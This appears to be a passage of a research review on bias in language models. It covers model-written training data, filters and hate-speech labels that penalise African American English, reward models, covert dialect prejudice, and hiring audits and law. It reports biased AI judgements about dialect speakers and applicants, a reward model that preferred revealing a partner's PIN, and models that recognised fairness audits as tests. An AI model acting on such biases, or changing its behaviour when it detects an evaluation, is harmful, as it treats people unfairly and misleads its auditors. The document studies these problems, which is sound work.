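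GPT-4o-mini instead recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and picked more women for jobs, after Li and colleagues replaced half of its 89,600 training biographies with model-written ones. They suggest that its developer's post-training for fairness had made it favour women, and that training on its own text reinforced this. The experiment had only one round, so it can't show whether the shift would have continued.

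Each model may pull text towards its own level of bias, which would reconcile these results. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-2b write new instructions from old ones for three generations, without retraining it. The share of instructions that leaned strongly towards one gender rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least biased set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% in the most biased. On a second measure, based on pronouns near occupations, bias again rose sharply in the least biased set but hardly changed in the most biased.

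Political slant shows a similar pattern in models that are retrained. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on US senators' tweets for 20 generations, adding new human tweets each time. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections became milder. A moderately left-wing collection moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left. These shifts would fit a pull towards a point somewhat left of centre. If social bias behaves the same way, repeated retraining makes a corpus more biased only where people's text is less biased than the model's.

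The proportion of human text mattered too. In a general Twitter collection, quality and diversity barely changed when a model wrote one sixteenth of the tweets added in each generation. The losses grew as the model's share rose to about half, then levelled off. In models trained on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter together, the properties of one site's text rarely affected the others, and 18 of the 21 statistically significant links were within a single site. Kovač and colleagues did not test bias in this experiment, but the result suggests that a drift in one part of the web could stay there.

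### What to expect from the web

The fairness collapse study is a poor model of a web corpus because it used one small model and one kind of text, and replaced its training set every round. If models wrote 24% of all new text, the limit in Taori and Hashimoto's formula would be δ ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3δ, so the feedback loop could add at most a third to the error of a single model. But the 24% figure covers both old and new pages in a crawl, and the share among new pages is probably higher. The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. If models wrote 80% of new text, the limit would be 5δ.

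The share also varies across the web. Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, and at 29.5% for .com sites and 5.8% for .gov sites. These figures count pages, not words, and include human text that a model only edited. Developers can lower the share in their training data by filtering. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used a detector's predictions to choose which texts to train on, which prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. It did not measure whether the method also limits social bias.

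The direction of any drift is harder to predict than its size. Much of the model-written text on the web probably comes from assistants. If those assistants resemble the OLMo assistants, their text could make women appear more often in later corpora and still teach the next model that nurses are more likely than carpenters to be women. Pretraining language models on successive web corpora and tracking their social bias would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

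## How filters, labels and ratings disadvantage African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own regular grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and "he at home" is a complete sentence without "is". Researchers have looked for bias against this dialect in the filters developers apply to training text, the labels on hate-speech datasets, the ratings that guide post-training and the judgements made by finished models. They found bias at every stage, but the evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others.

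### Filtering the training text

Researchers at Google built the web corpus C4 from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among other steps, they deleted every page that contained any word from a blocklist, which was originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters. The largely sexual clusters held only 31% of these pages, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

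The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures rely on dialect estimates from a program that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data on race. The program estimates how closely a text's vocabulary resembles that of tweets from areas with many Black, Hispanic, white or other residents.

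African American English made up 0.07% of the pages left after the blocklist was applied and 0.11% without the blocklist, according to *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). The blocklist is therefore not the main reason the dialect is so rare in the data. Either few web pages use it or earlier filters had already removed it. One of those filters dropped any page that a program scored as less than 99% likely to be English, and such programs misclassify African American English more often than other varieties.

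Many developers also keep only the pages that a classifier scores as high quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which was trained to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small. For instance, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point. The scores were also a poor measure of accuracy, as reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same.

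This study did not test dialect, though people sometimes take it as evidence of racial bias. When Gururangan and colleagues added each school's racial make-up to their analysis, the share of Black students had no significant effect.

Deas and colleagues did test dialect, using 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to web pages in African American English than to pages in the English associated with white Americans. However, they chose the pages with the same 2016 program, which their own checks found was often wrong. Three native speakers of the dialect read 1,054 pages from C4 that the program had labelled African American English. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages where the program gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those where it gave 90% or more. Many of the pages without these features were lists of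 search terms or rappers' names.

The filter test used only pages rated at least 80% likely to be in African American English, so some filters may have been rejecting junk. The 42% removal rate in C4 may also partly reflect junk. Both results are consistent with bias against the dialect, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how large that bias is.

The text that survives filtering may also misrepresent the dialect. Of the C4 pages where the readers found features of the dialect, they judged that 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The readers judged that about a quarter of the pages reinforced stereotypes, though they rarely agreed on which ones. The proportion was higher without the blocklist, so the list removed some harmful text.

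Reducing one bias may make another worse. Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier produced the lowest stereotype score of any data recipe that Yahia and colleagues tested. But Deas and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu corpus, which the same classifier selected, had the lowest share of African American English of any corpus they examined, at about nine pages in a million.

### Labels on hate speech

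Some of these filters are toxicity classifiers, which learn from text that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. In both, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35).

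The team then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its false positives, the tweets it flagged although the annotators had not.

| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The second classifier also made the opposite mistake. Among tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it classified 30.5% of the White-aligned ones as normal, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

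Overall accuracy hides this bias. The first classifier matched the annotators' labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. The accuracy and false-positive figures together imply that annotators labelled nearly nine in ten of the African American English tweets offensive, so the 46.3% false-positive rate is based only on the small remainder. That rate may also be too low, because if annotators wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the result counted as correct.

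To test whether annotators misjudge the dialect, Sap and colleagues had new groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. In 42.5% of ratings, workers given no information about dialect said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. Workers who were prompted to think about dialect or race may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily the right ones. Still, the labels depend on what annotators know about the writer.

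Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in five datasets labeled by different kinds of annotators. They trained a classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets from people whose language the 2016 program identified as mostly Black-aligned or mostly White-aligned. The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier flagged under one of its labels.

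| Annotators | Tweets in collection | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| US crowd workers | 24,783 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers | 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers, about half in Venezuela | 91,951 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

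Nobody had labelled the tweets, so these rates are not false-positive rates, and some of the gap may come from real differences in how often people swear. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with a form of the n-word that many Black Americans use casually, one classifier labelled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 65% of the White-aligned ones as hate speech. Even so, a system that labels most such tweets as hate speech would flag far more of Black users' tweets, because the word is 15 times as common in them.

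### Why merging the collections would not help

As with other pooled biases, labeling errors cancel out in a merged collection only if they lean in opposite directions, with some annotators too harsh on African American English and others too lenient. If every group is too harsh, merging roughly averages the gaps in error rates between dialects. More labels of the same kind then only help a classifier learn that average gap more precisely.

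Merging collections could even widen the gap through source confounding. Annotators labelled 77% of the tweets in the smaller of Sap and colleagues' two collections offensive, and 27% of those in the larger one abusive. The smaller collection also over-represents African American English, because its creators searched for keywords that are common in the dialect. If the dialect is rarer in the larger collection, a classifier trained on both could learn to associate the dialect with offence even if every label were correct. Both teams trained a separate classifier on each collection, so neither tested whether this happens.

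The agreement between the five collections is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two of them share some tweets, and the same program identified the dialect in every comparison, so its errors affect all five results.

### Reward models

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores an assistant's answers. It learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked, and developers then train the assistant to favor answers that score highly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English.

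In one study, researchers used a set of grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American English. All 17 models chose the better answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

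The models also scored translated answers lower than the originals, often by a wide margin. Awkward translations could explain this, since speakers of the dialect had rated text from the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine reward models scored African American English higher, six scored the other version higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets, which are a poor match for the answers to prompts that reward models normally score. Together, the results show that reward models become less accurate on machine-translated text, but not that they generally penalise the dialect as people write it.

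When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to answers in the same dialect as the prompt. Training on these scores would make an assistant less likely to reply in the user's dialect. Whether this is harmful is debatable, because in a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of the dialect preferred a chatbot that used standard English.

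### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how finished models judge people who write in African American English. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe each speaker. The most controlled version paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with their translations into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". A version with unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

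They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability of various next words. For the matched tweets, the association of a word with African American English is

association = average of log [P(word | African American English tweet) ÷ P(word | Standard American English tweet)].

The prompts contain no reference to race. If the probability of "lazy" is 0.03 after a tweet in African American English and 0.02 after its translation, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is positive.

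The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. The words that the models associated most strongly with African American English were closest to the 1933 choices for African Americans, and on average even more negative. The comparison is imperfect because people described African Americans as a group, while the models described the writers of particular tweets. A general bias against non-standard writing did not seem to explain the prejudice, based on tests with Appalachian English and with text containing errors. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "going to", were enough to trigger it.

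Hofmann and colleagues then tested three kinds of decision. In one, the models matched writers to 84 occupations. The average association with African American English was −0.046, which means a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after a tweet in the dialect. The jobs least associated with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, and the most associated included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association accounted for 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

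In the second test, the models had to convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In the third, they had to choose between a life sentence and the death penalty for a defendant who had committed first-degree murder. They chose death in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standard American English. Neither conviction rate is defensible, since a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, and no court would decide a case this way. Dialect alone can change a model's decision, but these tests don't show how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

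### Why human feedback left the prejudice in place

Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about African Americans directly. The table shows each model's five strongest associations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human feedback, but GPT-3 was not.

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
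| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the overt stereotypes became significantly weaker and more positive. The covert ones did not change significantly. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice by reducing only the overt kind.

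This is probably because training corrects only what people notice. Raters recognise an insult to Black people and mark it down. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so nothing in the training discourages a harsh judgement of someone who writes "they be feelin too real". This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training left most stereotyped preferences intact. But the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 covers only one pair of models and nine prompts, and the two models differed in other ways besides this training.

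Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but showed more covert prejudice. Adding more of the dialect to a corpus might therefore improve a model's understanding without making its judgements fairer.

### Newer models

The prejudice persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and all these differences were significant. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, and this difference was significant in 14 models. The gap in perceived intelligence was smaller than the gaps in education and professional tone (less than a quarter of the gap in tone), and it was significant in 11 models.

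*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 matched tweets with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The bias was larger when a model was given both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately, but this increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama.

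This matters because employers compare applicants with one another. But the matched tweets differ only in dialect, so a model can only use dialect to distinguish between them. Real applications differ in many ways, which could make dialect less important.

Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the tweets by dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues found that overt prejudice was milder, but they asked about African Americans, not their dialect. Post-training may have taught models to speak well of the people but not of the way they write. The human annotators in Sap and colleagues' experiment became more lenient when they knew the dialect, so an instruction that helps people judge fairly may make a model more biased.

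### Do the effects add up?

Each of these studies measures one stage. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) groups the filter, reward-model and covert-prejudice findings as "full-pipeline biases", but these come from separate studies of different systems. The results can't simply be added, because a removal rate, a false-positive rate and a difference in conviction rates have no common scale.

The clearest link is from labels to filters. If annotators mark harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, a toxicity filter trained on those labels will remove more of the dialect from the next corpus. Bias could plausibly accumulate this way, but the studies do not trace the effect through to a finished model. To measure the joint effect, researchers would have to train four models from the same raw text, one with no corrections, one with corrected filters, one with a corrected reward model and one with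 both corrected, and then compare how they rate matched tweets. If correcting both helped more than the two separate improvements combined, the stages would be reinforcing each other.

Existing results suggest that the covert stereotype of African American English speakers does not depend on C4's blocklist. Hofmann and colleagues found the same five strongest covert associations in T5, GPT-2 and RoBERTa: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Only T5 was trained on C4. GPT-2 was trained on pages that popular Reddit posts linked to, and RoBERTa on books, Wikipedia, news and other web text. The models also differ in design, so this is not a controlled comparison.

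## Discrimination in hiring

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes programs that a team at Amazon began writing in 2014 to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the programs neutral to particular terms, but they might still have discriminated in other ways.

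Dastin relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project and gave no figures for how much lower women scored. The tool was also returning almost random results, so bias may not have been the only reason Amazon shut it down. If the account is right, though, one collection of text was enough to make a recruitment program biased, without combining sources.

### Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured a similar problem on public data. They searched 16 snapshots of Common Crawl for lines that began with a person's name and occupation, and collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, removed the sentence stating the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiters make a similar judgment when they search the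 web for candidates. Several of the studies of debiasing and model-written text later used this dataset.

The team compared three kinds of classifier. One recorded which words a biography contained, one averaged the words' fastText vectors, and one was a neural network that processed the words in order. For each occupation, they calculated the equal-opportunity gap between women and men.

The first classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so for every 1,000 surgeons, the classifier recognised about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. Women were therefore about 12% of the surgeons it recognised.

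| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons in the data | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Surgeons the classifier recognised | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |

A recruiter who contacted only the people labelled as surgeons would therefore start with a group even more male than the profession. In general, if π is women's share of an occupation, and the classifier recognises a fraction f of the women and m of the men, then

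women's share of those recognised = πf ÷ (πf + (1 − π)m),

which is lower than π whenever f is lower than m.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call this "compounding" an imbalance, meaning that a decision makes an under-represented group even rarer. The term does not refer to extra bias from combining text sources. Across occupations, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in their favour was 0.82 to 0.86 for the three classifiers, so men also tended to lose out where they were the minority.

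To see how much the classifiers relied on explicit signs of gender, the team removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she". This changed 5.5% of the first classifier's predictions, 12.2% of the second's and 4.6% of the third's. The first classifier had labelled some female surgeons as professors or physicians, but it labelled them as surgeons once their biographies used male pronouns.

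Deleting names, pronouns and titles before training narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, but the gaps still had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 with women's share of the occupation. The remaining words still indicated gender. Given equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a program correctly guessed a person's gender from the stripped biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, and words such as "husband" and "women" were among its best clues. Amazon's engineers had the same problem when they neutralised individual terms. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because men and women in the same occupation have different specialisms.

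De-Arteaga and colleagues then simulated ten rounds in which the people recognised in one round formed the pool for the next, and the minority gender's share kept shrinking. With the surgeon figures held constant, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, 9.2% and 7.2% over three rounds. The share keeps falling only if the classifier makes new mistakes in each round. If the same classifier read the same biographies again, it would recognise the same people, and women's share would stay at 11.6%.

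### Résumé audits of language models

To study hiring decisions, researchers borrow a method from labour economics, in which economists send employers pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. In the largest recent US experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

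The first results for language models mostly pointed the same way, but later ones were mixed. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models that match résumés to jobs. The models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of comparisons (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*), and in the rest they either favoured men or showed no clear preference. In 2025, An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. In the same year, Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to their prompts and found that interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

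Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design of the Fortune 500 experiment with 14 models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women. The table shows which group got more interviews, and by how many percentage points, for six of the models.

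| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, almost exactly matched the racial gap among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, although two of those nine results were no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

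A model with a small average gap can still make many inconsistent decisions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that it chose only the Black candidate about 2,180 times and only the White candidate about 1,460 times. A Black applicant could therefore lose an interview because of their name, even when the model favours Black applicants on average.

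More recent models show less sign of bias in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For hiring, they put 40 pairs of names on each of 12 profiles and had the models rate applicants from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons between racial or gender groups was significant after correction. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', which may be a small real advantage.

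A null result is only useful if the test could have detected a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.05 and 0.10. After adding more hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. However, the hiring test used only 12 profiles, and names were the only sign of race.

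Keita and colleagues found a consistent advantage for men when they asked about pay instead of interviews. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) then estimated a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

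The male and female versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the pay estimate for every model, in both the ordinary recruiter and senior expert roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Much of the pay gap therefore came from how the résumés described people. Real men and women may also describe themselves differently, but the researchers had a language model write most of these phrases and did not check them with human readers.

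### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the reversal between GPT-3.5 and later models. They propose that GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for White names from its pretraining text, that developers then overcorrected, and that newer methods brought the models closer to neutral. This fits the finding that post-training made female characters more common in Olmo's stories. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and an earlier audit of a few models by Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender. Gao and colleagues also did not test their explanation directly by comparing a model before and after post-training.

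Whether a model favours men or women also depends on the task. A salary estimate is partly a prediction about the labour market, where men earn more on average, so a model can favour men by predicting accurately. An interview decision is a recommendation, and post-training may have made models more cautious about those. This could explain why men do better in salary audits and women in interview audits. When ChatGPT scored résumés it had written itself, the gender it favoured changed with the applicant's age.

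Prompts change the results too. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. An audit with a bare prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when an employer gives it a long description of the company and the job.

Detecting an audit may also change a model's behaviour. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. This doesn't show that the equal rankings hid a preference, because the models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed. When the applications differed in quality, the models mentioned a possible fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time. In those rankings, the candidate listed first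 gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any difference between groups. Auditors who always list the same group first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

Finally, a name is only one sign of identity, so models that treat Black and White names alike may still penalise African American English in a cover letter, as the dialect studies suggest. These results do not all show bias in the same direction. Several models trained on many biased sources favour women and Black applicants in hiring, so training on such sources does not always lead to discrimination against them.

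### Small disadvantages over several steps

Even a small bias can matter if applicants meet it repeatedly. Recruitment often has several steps, such as a keyword filter, a résumé score, an online test and an automated interview. US employers have long checked such steps with the four-fifths guideline, which compares the selection rates of two groups:

selection ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group.

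A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes the group.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply for jobs, and each of four steps passes 50% of the remaining men but only 45% of the remaining women.

| | Men remaining | Women remaining | Ratio for this step | Ratio overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
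| Step 2 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Step 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Step 4 | 625 | 410 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Each of the four steps meets the guideline, but the whole process fails it because 0.9⁴ = 0.66. An employer that bought four products and checked each one separately would miss the problem. The disparity multiplies from one decision to the next, so it would occur even if all four products had learned from the same text.

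Disadvantages compound across steps only if each step also adds a new one. If all four products penalised the same feature of a résumé, the first would remove most of the people affected, and the later ratios would move towards 1. Biases in opposite directions partly cancel, as they do in pooled text. For example, a step with a ratio of 0.9 followed by one that favours women by 10% gives a combined ratio of 0.99. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento's proof that two classifiers can each meet a standard of fairness but fail it together when an organisation uses one after the other.

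On this scale, the audited gaps are more serious when fewer applicants succeed. If a model accepts 50% of White applicants and 47.88% of Black applicants, a 2.12-point gap like GPT-3.5's, the ratio is 0.96. Four such steps in a row would give 0.84, which still meets the guideline. If the model accepts only 10% of White applicants, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.79, which fails the guideline in a single step. The surgeon classifier would also fail in a single step, with a ratio of 54.5 ÷ 71 = 0.77.

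### When many employers use the same model

Applicants usually try more than one employer, and a mistake by one matters less if another is likely to decide differently. Bommasani and colleagues warned in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that shared models and training data could remove this protection, because many employers would then reject the same people.

Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of passing the screening at each of ten companies. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 80%. The applicant passes two screenings on average in both cases, but with the shared model, one applicant in five passes all ten and the other four pass none.

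Sharing a model harms individuals more clearly than it widens the gap between groups. If a second group has a rejection rate of 82%, the share of its members whom every company rejects is 14% with independent decisions and 82% with the shared model. The shared model completely excludes far more people from both groups, but the gap between the groups in complete exclusion is 2 points, compared with 3 under independent decisions.

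Real employers' decisions fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. Companies that buy the same software may advertise different jobs and set different requirements, so the software won't necessarily reject the same applicants everywhere. Buying from different suppliers doesn't make their decisions fully independent, because different language models often make the same errors.

### Mobley v. Workday

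A lawsuit in California may reveal more about how such software works in practice. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

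Workday supplies the software and the employers do the hiring, so the court first had to decide whether anyone could sue Workday. In July 2024, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The disputed claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this position "odd" for a Californian company and said it would expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country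 (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

These rulings concern whether the case can continue. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides that the allegations would support it if true, and leaves the evidence for later. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against Mobley, and none has traced a rejection to a model's training text. A biased shared model could explain rejections at 100 companies, but so could criteria that the employers set themselves, strong competition or a poor match with the jobs. To tell these explanations apart, the court would need to know which decisions the software made, what information it used and how it treated comparable applicants.

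### Disparate impact in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Most résumé audits test for this unequal treatment by comparing résumés that differ only in a sign of the applicant's identity. Title VII also covers disparate impact, in which a practice looks neutral but excludes one group disproportionately. A program that never receives an applicant's gender but rejects women more often because of their choice of verbs might fall under this rule.

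In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Because the applicant has to identify a particular practice, a disadvantage spread over four hiring stages with ratios of 0.9 each may be harder to challenge than a single stage with a ratio of 0.66.

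The four-fifths guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional. The Office objects that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so pressure them to hire by race. Under its reading, disparate impact matters only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office also presumes that tests and other selection procedures are job-related, and would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices.

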